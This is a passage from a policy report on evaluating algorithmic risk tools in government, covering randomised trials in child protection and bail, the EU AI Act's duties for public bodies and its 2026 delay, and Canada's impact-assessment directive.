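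A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a different pattern. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. There was no evidence that racial gaps widened. Fewer reports are a less reliable sign of safety than fewer injuries, partly because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the reports. Still, a score can evidently lead one agency to intervene more and leave another's rate of intervention unchanged, so a county can't assume that its staff will respond as Colorado's did.

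Neither agency made decisions on the score alone. Colorado law ruled this out because it requires investigation of some allegations and forbids investigation of others, whatever the score. So Grimon and Mills calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule would have done no better than staff who had the score, and it would have led the county to investigate more Hispanic and low-income families.

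### Bail decisions in Dane County

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment rates three risks: that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

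Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a simple way of randomising cases. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see which number was next, so they couldn't steer a case into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

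The trial assigned cases for about 30 months from mid-2017. These results, calculated from the published counts, cover cases assigned in the first 12 months, with each person followed for a year.

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

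Chance could easily explain every difference in the table. Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each of the judge's decisions with the recommendation, which the computer had produced for every case. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without the printout and in 75.5 per cent when it was available. So the score probably changed some decisions, but in both directions, and the number of signature bonds stayed the same.

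### Outcomes that nobody can observe

To judge whether those changes were improvements, a researcher has to count two kinds of error. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, which appears in the records. The other is setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, which can't appear in the records because the person never got one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any decision that prevents the outcome needed to judge it from being observed.

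Ben-Michael and colleagues use the lottery to solve part of the problem. It assigned people to the two groups at random, so the share who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both, apart from luck. Subtracting the share who got a signature bond and committed no crime from this unknown total leaves the share who got cash bail unnecessarily.

| Per 100 cases | Judge without score | Judge with score |
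|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | X − 52.4 | X − 53.1 |
| Total errors | X − 30.0 | X − 31.8 |

Nobody knows the total number of errors in either group, but X cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. With the score, the judge made nearly two fewer errors per 100 cases, but the margin of error is about seven in either direction, so the difference could be due to chance. For missed court dates and violent crimes, the judge did slightly worse with the score, again within the margin of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues also conclude that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

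The method depends on the score affecting defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge had told a defendant about a high score, and the warning had changed how that person behaved, the calculation would be wrong. The method also gives an unnecessary cash bail the same weight as a crime, though a court that disagrees can change the weights.

Judging the formula on its own is harder because it didn't set bail for any group of defendants. The records show what happened when the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, but not what would have happened under a signature bond when the formula recommended one and the judge required cash. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results the formula could have had. For missed court dates and violent crimes, it did significantly worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required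 cash bail too often. It recommended cash in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 per cent.

They also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it too did worse than the judge. The analysis dates from October 2024, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. The model also did not advise a judge in a live case, which is how a court would be more likely to use one. A court or benefit office could test that use with the same kind of lottery, for instance by giving officials an AI summary of every second file. It would have to save the exact text each official saw, because a language model may summarise the same file differently each time. It should also measure whether decisions were correct, because a fluent but misleading summary may lead an official to the wrong answer faster.

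### The ethics of a lottery

Some people find it wrong to choose at random which families get a tool that might protect a child. If the estimate for injuries in Colorado is right, children in the group without the score had about 80 more injury admissions than they would have had with it. If the tool had been harmful, the other group would have suffered instead. The families had no say, and many never learned that anyone had reported them.

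The best reply is that nobody knew beforehand which group would do better. An agency that gives a new tool to all its staff at once is also experimenting on families without asking them, and it learns less. In both trials, the group without the score got the usual service, and officials could disregard the score. Harvard University's ethics board approved the Dane County experiment.

A trial is sometimes infeasible or unethical, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe their trend analysis as useful in such cases. Robodebt needed legal review rather than a trial, because a lottery would still have sent unlawful debts to half as many people. An agency should settle whether a tool is lawful and run a shadow test before it randomises cases. It should also decide in advance when it would stop the trial early, with an interim safety check like the one in the MASAI breast screening trial.

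An agency that has already decided to adopt a tool can still randomise the order in which its offices receive it. Every office eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. This takes time, which agencies don't always allow. StateScoop reported in December 2025 that Idaho planned to start piloting a child protection model in January and extend it across the state in March. A two-month pilot can find software faults, but it is hardly long enough to show whether children are safer.

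### Small samples and rare harms

Amsterdam's pilot, with nearly 1,600 applications, was too small to detect a modest bias, and even trials several times larger can miss important effects. The Colorado trial had about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 per cent change in removals, the outcome that parents may fear most. In Dane County, violent crime was 1.1 percentage points higher with the score. By the formula used for Amsterdam, the trial there would have needed about 7,000 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

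Deaths are far rarer. If one reported child in 1,000 dies and a tool halves that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 children in each group to detect the improvement. At the Colorado county's pace, the trial would take 28 years.

Researchers can measure more common harms that tend to accompany a rare one, as Grimon and Mills did with injuries. This works if the tool affects both in the same way, and they can't verify that it does. Agencies should therefore still investigate every death or serious injury individually, whatever the trial's average results are.

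Agencies can also pool their cases. In August 2026 the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot predictive risk models in child welfare (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). ACF lists evaluating outcomes among the uses for the money. If several of the ten assigned their tools by lottery and recorded the same outcomes, they could study effects on Black or Hispanic children that no single county can detect.

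That would be worth doing, because officials are more optimistic than the evidence warrants. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) cites randomised trials and other studies as evidence that these models could reduce disparities. Allegheny's results support that, with the reservations already described. But the smaller gaps in Colorado could be due to chance, and the Northampton researchers report only that they found no widening of disparities.

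### Staff who learn and models that change

A trial can also underestimate a tool's benefit because staff learn from it. A social worker who has seen hundreds of scores may start to look for the same warning signs in cases without a score. Decisions then improve in both groups, and the difference between them shrinks. Grimon and Mills checked for this by dividing the trial into four periods. The benefit was about the same in the first three, which suggests little learning, but the estimates are imprecise. They found no benefit in the last period, possibly because they had too little time to observe those children.

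The problem could be greater in Dane County, where, as Grimon and Mills point out, the study covered a single judge, who saw cases of both kinds. The study also can't show how other judges would respond. The Colorado trial involved about 170 workers, so its result depends much less on one person's habits.

To prevent learning from spreading between the groups, an agency can assign whole offices instead of individual cases. This requires a larger trial, because cases from the same office tend to resemble each other. The number of cases must rise by a factor of

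1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of cases per office and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same office. With 100 cases per office and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs almost three times as many cases. If the tool is simple and staff mostly use it to look up facts, assigning individual cases is probably the better choice.

A model may change before the results of an evaluation are ready. Allegheny replaced its original model in November 2018 and updated it again in January 2019, so an evaluation that covers those years averages the effects of several tools. The Colorado trial ended in March 2022, and Grimon and Mills were still correcting their analysis in February 2026. In an earlier draft, teams with the score seemed slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. The effect disappeared when the researchers excluded 544 children whose cases had gone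 to overflow groups that never consulted the tool.

A trial is still worth running, because an agency that skips it knows even less about the new version. After a minor update, the agency can check whether the new model ranks old cases similarly. After a major one, it should test again, and the simplest way is to keep a small lottery running permanently. Allegheny's hotline makes more than 80 decisions a day. If staff made one in ten without the score, the county would have about 2,000 comparison cases a year, enough to detect a change of about three percentage points in an outcome that affects 30 per cent of children. But the more convincing the evidence that a score protects children, the harder it is to justify withholding it from even a tenth of them. Once that evidence is strong, the county could limit the lottery to the first months after each major update, when it again does not know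 whether the tool helps.

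## What the EU AI Act requires of public bodies

Colorado and Dane County ran their trials by choice, but the European Union (EU) will make some checks on government AI compulsory under its AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Two people must confirm certain biometric matches, outside assessors must check a few kinds of system, and public bodies must assess the impact of most high-risk systems before using them. The Act permits trials on real cases but doesn't require them.

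### Which public uses count as high-risk

Whether a public body's system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and the European Commission gives examples in two guides, *Essential Services* and *Law Enforcement*.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Flagging applications for a fraud investigation; ranking applicants for social housing | Translating applications; choosing which office handles them |
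| Policing | Estimating whether a person will reoffend; judging whether a video is genuine | Forecasting where burglaries will happen; reading number plates |
| Migration | Helping to assess asylum or visa applications; estimating whether a traveller is a security risk | Checking travel documents |
| Courts | Helping a judge to research the law and apply it to the facts | Anonymising judgments |

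The benefits category is broad enough to include a model that only flags applications, because a flag can delay or stop a payment even if a caseworker makes the decision. Amsterdam's Smart Check would have been high-risk for this reason. The policing category has a large gap because it excludes forecasts about places rather than people. The Dutch police's crime forecasting system, which failed the Court of Audit's test on several counts, would probably not count as high-risk.

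The Act's list of high-risk uses has no entry for child protection, so it is unclear whether the Act would cover a tool like Allegheny County's. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A public body can therefore do great harm with simple automation that the Act does not cover.

Some systems within a listed use are exempt because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, decides whether this exemption applies. Systems that profile people are never exempt, and this includes most fraud-scoring systems. The European Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits, because the caseworker must still read the relevant parts of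 the reports. However, a caseworker with a long queue may read only the summary, which would let the software influence the decision.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, postponing the classification of systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system). It did not postpone the rules on outside assessment and registration, but these have little effect until the classification rules apply.

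Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Nobody may use AI to predict from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, and police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes.

Public bodies get more time for systems they already use. An agency that starts using a benefits model in November 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, provided it does not significantly change the model's design. If it starts in January 2028, it must comply from the first day, so an agency with a doubtful model has a reason to launch it early.

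### Two people for one face match

Article 14 requires providers to design every high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and paragraph 5 adds double verification for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This excludes a passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity. Under the amended text in the Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

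Under the Act, police who already have a suspect and want to use facial recognition to find him in recorded footage need authorisation from a court or similar authority, at the latest within 48 hours of starting. They don't need authorisation to identify an unknown suspect from evidence of the crime. For example, if a camera films a man robbing a pharmacy, the police can use the software to compare a still from the film with custody photographs without asking a court.

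Under the rule, one trained officer compares the still with the top candidate's photograph, and a second officer repeats the comparison. The system logs who checked. If both officers confirm the match, the police may use it, for instance to seek a warrant. If the second officer rejects it, the police can't act on it, but they may still follow other leads, such as a witness or a fingerprint.

If national law exempts the police because it considers a second verification disproportionate, the first officer's confirmation satisfies Article 14(5). Another article still forbids the police to make a decision that harms a person legally based only on the software's output. But the Act doesn't specify how much more they need, and some forces may treat one officer's quick look as sufficient.

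As the earlier arithmetic showed, a second officer prevents most wrong confirmations only if the two officers' errors are largely independent. The rule's value therefore depends heavily on the word "separately", but the Act doesn't define it or say that the second officer must be unaware of the first one's answer. Under recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two may be the person operating the system, who has seen the ranked list and may already have a favourite. To get the full benefit, a police force would have to make the second check blind on its own initiative.

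The exemption is available for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It applies only where the requirement has already been found disproportionate in EU or national law, so a police chief can't make that decision during an investigation. But the Act sets no test for disproportionality and doesn't limit the exemption to emergencies, so a parliament could apparently exempt every police search. The rule would then still apply to a stadium that may lawfully identify visitors by their faces, but not to the police.

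A narrower exemption could meet the need for speed. If officers are looking for an abducted child, one could act on a match at once and a second could check it within the hour. In the pharmacy robbery, the film is already a day old, so the few minutes a second comparison takes are a small burden.

### Why benefit decisions need only one official

In recital 73, the legislators justified the rule by pointing to the serious consequences of a wrong match. They also had evidence of uneven errors, and *Recital 32*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, warns that inaccurate remote identification can produce biased results and discrimination. Both arguments apply beyond facial recognition, since a wrong benefit decision can leave a family unable to pay its rent, and the Dutch student finance agency's risk profile was also biased.

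The nature of the task better explains the difference. A face match is a single claim that two images show the same person, and a second officer can check it by looking at the same images. A benefit decision may depend on payslips, household arrangements and a disputed point of law, so a proper second check means redoing much of the work. Benefits offices also make far more decisions than police forces make face matches, and most of those decisions grant the benefit or change it only slightly.

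That is a good reason not to require two officials for every benefit decision, but a weak reason to exempt fraud findings and large repayment demands, which are rarer and can ruin people. The Act requires only ordinary oversight for these decisions, which means the official must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* treats oversight as sociotechnical, so that it depends on people and their work as well as on software. A provider can show that its screen has an override button, but officials' willingness to press it depends on the office where the system is used.

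### When an outsider must assess the system

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must establish that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Providers of systems for benefits, policing, migration and courts do this themselves, unless the system involves biometrics. They check their quality management and technical documentation, sign a declaration and register the system. A city that builds its own fraud model is both provider and deployer, so it would assess its own model.

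Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Omnibus. The assessor is normally a notified body, an organisation approved by a national authority. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator assesses it instead. Assessment by a regulator is closer to independent inspection than the usual arrangement, in which the provider chooses and pays the notified body.

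Even providers of biometric systems can avoid an outside assessment if they fully apply harmonised standards, the detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. Until the others are published, providers of face recognition can't use them to avoid an outside assessment. The missing standards will make the requirements clearer, but they will also let more providers of biometric systems assess themselves.

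The legislators limited outside assessment partly because few certifiers had experience with AI, and they described the limit as suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can extend outside assessment to benefits, policing or courts without a new law, though Parliament or member governments could object. Fraud models that can stop a payment would be sensible systems to add first.

### The impact assessment and the register

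Article 27 requires public bodies to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. Private companies that provide public services must do the same. The assessment has to cover six matters:

- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they may suffer
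- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

For Smart Check, Amsterdam would have had to identify the possible harms to honest applicants, such as a home visit or a late payment, and set up a way for people to complain. But it could still have launched the model against the advice of its client council. The legislators encourage, but do not require, deployers to involve affected groups and independent experts. The city would have had to send its results to the regulator but would not have needed the regulator's approval.

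Under the Omnibus, an agency can reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises some AI systems, is also to develop a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. The questionnaire would help a small municipality with no specialist, though it could encourage officials to tick boxes without investigating.

Public bodies must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, with a summary of the impact assessment. This should give residents much more information than the Dutch register did in 2024, when it omitted most of the central government's AI systems. But police, migration and border authorities register in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, so an asylum seeker could not look up which system assessed her application.

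A provider that considers its system exempt must also register it. The Omnibus removed the requirement that the entry include a short summary of the provider's reasons, so the public will learn which exemption a provider claims but not why it believes the exemption applies. National authorities can still request the full reasoning.

### What regulators can demand and stop

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, a term from product safety law for the regulators that check goods on sale. They can demand a high-risk AI system's documents and training data, and its source code if other ways of checking the system have failed. They can also investigate whether a provider wrongly claimed an exemption. For systems used by the police, border authorities and courts, the regulator must be a data protection authority or a body with similar independence.

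Unlike the Netherlands Court of Audit, these regulators can order an operator to correct or withdraw a system that breaches the Act and endangers people's rights, normally within 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the regulator can restrict or prohibit the system. Each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies, but an order to stop using a system may matter more to a welfare office than a fine.

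Under the 2024 text, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, could request documents directly from the organisations that held them. The Omnibus routes their requests under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any powers to ask directly under other laws. If the documents don't settle whether a system discriminates, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. In the DUO case, such a test could have exposed the bias years earlier if somebody had suspected it.

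Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that agencies may not normally process. The Omnibus lets deployers as well as providers use such data if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. They may not let other parties access it, which could make it harder to bring in an outside auditor. The new permission also does not require deployers to look for bias, so an agency that does not want to find it can choose not to test.

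### Sandboxes and tests on real cases

The Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before use, against measures and thresholds set in advance. They may do all of this testing in a laboratory. Articles 57 to 61 offer two routes for testing under more realistic conditions.

In a regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a regulator. Every member state must have access to at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. Data protection authorities take part if the system uses personal data. A provider that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines but still has to pay for any damage it causes. In a sandbox, providers may also reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop certain systems in the public interest, including ones that improve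 public services. Reuse for police work also needs a basis in a specific law.

Providers can also test a system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan is considered approved unless national law requires an explicit answer. Special terms apply to the police if asking for consent would prevent the test.

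| | Ordinary test | Police test without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Six months, plus up to six more if the provider gives reasons | The same |
| Consent | Informed consent, which people can withdraw at any time | Not needed |
| Outputs | Officials must be able to reverse or disregard them | The same, and the test must not affect anyone negatively |
| Personal data | Deleted if a person withdraws and asks for this | Deleted after the test |

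A police force that tests face recognition on a crowd without consent could not use a match to arrest someone, since an arrest is clearly a negative effect. In practice, it would have to run something close to a shadow test, which protects the public.

The terms on consent and reversibility fit welfare less well. If Amsterdam had needed consent from the people in its pilot, applicants with something to hide could have refused, and the city would have tested its fraud model on unusually honest people. Others might have agreed because they feared that a refusal would count against them, a risk that is even greater for asylum seekers. Reversing an output is also only a partial remedy, because a city can repay a benefit it stopped but can't undo an unannounced home visit.

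The 12-month limit makes it difficult to run trials that measure outcomes. The trials in Colorado, Northampton County and Dane County all lasted longer. An EU agency could avoid both the limit and the consent rule by completing its own conformity assessment and putting the system into service, then introducing it office by office in random order. This approach would be lawful and could produce good evidence, but it means an agency needs people's consent for a short test and not for permanent use.

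The public may not hear of a test. Providers must register tests in the EU database, but only regulators and the Commission can see the entries unless the provider agrees to publish them.

### The dispute over exemptions, self-assessment and delay

When the Act was negotiated in 2023, member states' governments argued that police must be able to use AI and keep sensitive operational data confidential. As with the British advances model, that is a good reason to hide operational details but not everything else. The closed part of the register also hides whether a police force uses face recognition.

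Rights groups object to the exemptions and to self-assessment. In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations urged lawmakers to remove the exemption for minor tasks because it let companies decide whether the law applied to them. Access Now, a digital rights group, called the Act a victory for industry and law enforcement when Parliament passed it in March 2024. The group also made a submission to the Commission's consultation on the high-risk rules in June and July 2025 (Access Now, 2025). In the earlier cases, several agencies judged their own systems acceptable until an outsider measured them, which supports the complaint about self-assessment. The Act partly answers the objection by banning exemptions for systems that profile people, but providers also decide for themselves whether their systems profile anyone.

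Many companies wanted a longer delay than they got. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the extra time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the delay leaves the main problem, excessive demands on high-risk systems, unsolved. She considers the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, providers will face the same burden in December 2027.

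The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance costlier than expected. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have allowed the duties to begin before December 2027 if the Commission confirmed that the necessary support was ready. The legislators chose a fixed date, which gives agencies certainty but rules out an earlier start.

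The missing standards are a good reason to give software providers more time, but a weaker reason to delay the duties of public bodies. A police force can have a second officer compare two photographs without a technical standard. A welfare office can describe who might lose income and how they can complain, although it may need information from a provider that isn't yet obliged to supply it. The legislators could have kept the original date for these duties, at least for systems that public bodies build themselves. Nothing in the Omnibus prevents an agency from carrying out the duties before December 2027.

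## Canada and South Korea: safeguards that rise with the stakes

Canadian federal departments score their own AI systems with a questionnaire, and a higher score brings more duties. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, duties depend mostly on a system's purpose. South Korea has had a law on AI in public administration since August 2026, but its government is still preparing the impact assessments the law provides for.

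### How Canada scores a system

Canada's rule is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Treasury Board, the Cabinet committee responsible for federal administration, launched it in 2019 and last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts to design a system and again before launch, and must publish the second version.

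The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring, in which 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points. The examples below come from the government's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Example of a question | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Is the project under intense public scrutiny? | 22 |
| System | Who developed it? | 17 |
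| Algorithm | Is it difficult to explain? | 15 |
| Decision | Does it concern social assistance? | 8 |
| Impact | Can the effects be reversed? | 52 |
| Data | Does the system use personal information? | 55 |

A system that scores up to 25 per cent of the points is at level I (little or no impact), up to 50 per cent is level II (moderate), up to 75 per cent is level III (high), and anything above that is level IV (very high). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover precautions. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, or 62, its risk score is reduced by 15 per cent.

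The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* explains that Treasury Board officials set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. The total therefore reflects policy choices, and the low weight given to the decision and its impact is questionable. A department that gave the worst possible answer to every question about them would score 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is only level II unless the other four areas add about 27 points. Poor data can do harm, but a simple system with good data can also do harm if it stops a family's income.

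### What each level adds

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out the current duty to consult experts. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the draft of its latest revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), agree on human decisions and approval at the upper levels.

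| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Approval | Senior programme official (2024 draft) | Senior programme official (2024 draft) | Head of the department | Treasury Board |
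| Testing, monitoring and a published assessment | Required | Required | Required | Required |

At the two lower levels, software may refuse a benefit on its own, although the 2024 draft provides for staff to check the software's quality and override it. At the two upper levels, one official is enough to make the decision. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft requires double verification of individual decisions. The two experts at level IV check the system before launch, so they can't catch later mistakes in individual claims.

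Peer review is closer to independent inspection. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include being paid for the review. They start by checking whether the department has assigned the right impact level. If the department's answers don't match the evidence, reviewers should pause until it has addressed the discrepancy. They then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security. The department must publish the full review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

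But the department chooses the reviewer, who may be a paid vendor or work elsewhere in the federal government. The guide recommends someone from outside the department and advises against two departments reviewing each other's work, but it doesn't require either precaution. Reviewers may also assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so they can accept a department's bias test without repeating it. The senior official in charge of the programme considers the report before launch, but the reviewer cannot block the launch.

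*SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for applying American risk guidance in Canada, lists an independent audit among the duties at level IV. That overstates the official requirement, which is a review by experts the department chooses.

Canada's rules on access are stronger. Both the 2023 text and the draft require departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to test it and have outsiders audit it. The Dutch identity office lacked clear terms of this kind for its passport photo software and could not find out how the software assessed faces.

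### One benefits model at two levels

Suppose a federal department buys a machine-learning model that flags disability benefit claims for investigation, but officers still decide every claim. The points below are invented for illustration.

| Area | The department's main answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Serves disabled people; a likely target for fraud | 13 of 22 |
| System | A private company built it | 8 of 17 |
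| Algorithm | Finds patterns in old cases; hard to explain | 9 of 15 |
| Decision | Concerns social assistance | 5 of 8 |
| Impact | Lost income is hard to reverse and may last months | 30 of 52 |
| Data | Personal information from several sources; possible bias | 29 of 55 |
| **Total** | | **94 of 169** |

The score is 56 per cent, so the model is at level III. The department has to test it for bias, commission and publish a review by at least one expert, and get approval from the department's head. An officer must make the final decision on each claim, and the department must explain any refusal to the claimant and tell them how to challenge it.

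Suppose the department also reports enough precautions to earn 62 of the 77 points. The discount cuts its risk score to about 80, or 47 per cent, which puts the same model at level II. The model no longer needs the department head's approval, and the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision. Good precautions deserve some credit, but removing another precaution is an odd reward, especially when a wrongly refused claimant would lose just as much money.

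The department could even earn the discount without consulting anyone. Consultation is worth 10 points and the other precautions 67, so a department can reach 62 on those alone. It might then never hear an objection like the one Amsterdam's client council raised about proportionality.

A model's score can also fall when a department doesn't know an answer, because the guidance tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. If unknown answers took 10 points off the original 94, the model's score would fall to just under 50 per cent, which is level II. This is tolerable in the first assessment, when much of the design is still open, but before launch the rule rewards departments for not finding out the answers.

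Two changes would fix most of this. A "very high impact" answer on someone's rights, health or income could put a system at level III or above, whatever its total score. In the assessment before launch, an unknown answer could count as the worst one.

### Which systems escape the directive

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the directive also covers systems that follow rules written by people. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to software that helps with any step of a decision affecting someone's rights or interests. This includes software that produces fraud scores, or summaries that an officer reads before deciding on a benefit.

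The directive would probably have covered Robodebt too, since Australia's averaging replaced an official's judgement about whether a person owed money. But the guide exempts software that only automates calculations, and officials who wanted to avoid the directive could have described averaging as a calculation.

The directive does not require a pilot, but it covers any pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, whereas American rules exempt some pilots. It does not cover shadow tests or trials on sample data. This limit is sensible because a department can experiment freely until its system starts to affect people. Amsterdam could have run its 2022 shadow test without meeting the directive's requirements, but before its 2023 pilot it would have needed an assessment and, unless the model scored at level I, a published expert review.

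Several important uses remain outside:

- The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that established it. The agency pays child benefits as well as collecting taxes, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal also took place in a tax authority.
- The directive does not cover the armed forces. National security systems are exempt too, though the government asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.
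- Systems that a department built or bought before April 2020 are exempt until it significantly modifies them. Routine retraining of a model doesn't count.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and does not bind the provinces, which run child protection and most social assistance. In Canada, it would therefore not cover many of the decisions examined elsewhere in this report.

### How far departments comply

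The public record includes individual assessments but no compliance rate. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has assessments of a border agency's smartphone app with facial recognition and of a tool that sorts applications from visitors to Canada. The government's progress page lists the directive's amendments, but it has no figures on how many systems were assessed, how many were reviewed, or how many were launched without either step.

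For years the government could not have calculated such a rate, because it did not know how many systems it had. In August 2025 Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official responsible for data, told Global News that there was no "full and complete list" of federal AI uses. The first public register followed in November. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), it covers more than 400 systems in 42 institutions, some still experimental. Officials compiled the register from existing records, including published assessments, information requests and answers to Parliament, so it may omit systems that departments had never disclosed.

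*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 register entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. Internal systems can still affect the public, for example by flagging claims for an officer. The entries described technology and efficiency but included little about staff training, human discretion or uncertainty. The study examined how departments described their systems and did not test whether the systems complied. The register fields listed in the paper include developer, data sources and results, but not impact level or peer review, so anyone looking for missing reviews would have to match systems with assessments one by one.

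The rules have led to very different results in two published cases. One is a Government of Canada assessment of a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, which identifies claims where it predicts no change in benefits. The department rated the model level I under an older version of the questionnaire, so it needed neither a peer review nor a notice to claimants. Agents manually check a random selection of these claims, which few of the agencies in earlier sections did. But no outside expert had to confirm that level I was right for a system that can affect an unemployed person's income.

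The immigration department had its tool for sorting visitor applications reviewed by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, according to IRIU's *Peer Review by Shared Services Canada* (2026). The reviewer was outside the department but inside the same government, which the directive allows. An IT agency may well understand the software, but it is less obviously the right body to judge whether the sorting is fair to applicants.

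*SCITUS* gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. An audit of what departments had finished by then would now be timely.

### South Korea's law and ethics standard

South Korea's Act on promoting AI- and data-based administration, which revises an earlier law on the use of data in government, took effect on 28 August 2026. 강 (2026) reports in *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련* that the Act combines measures to spread AI, such as shared infrastructure and staff training, with ethics standards and impact assessments.

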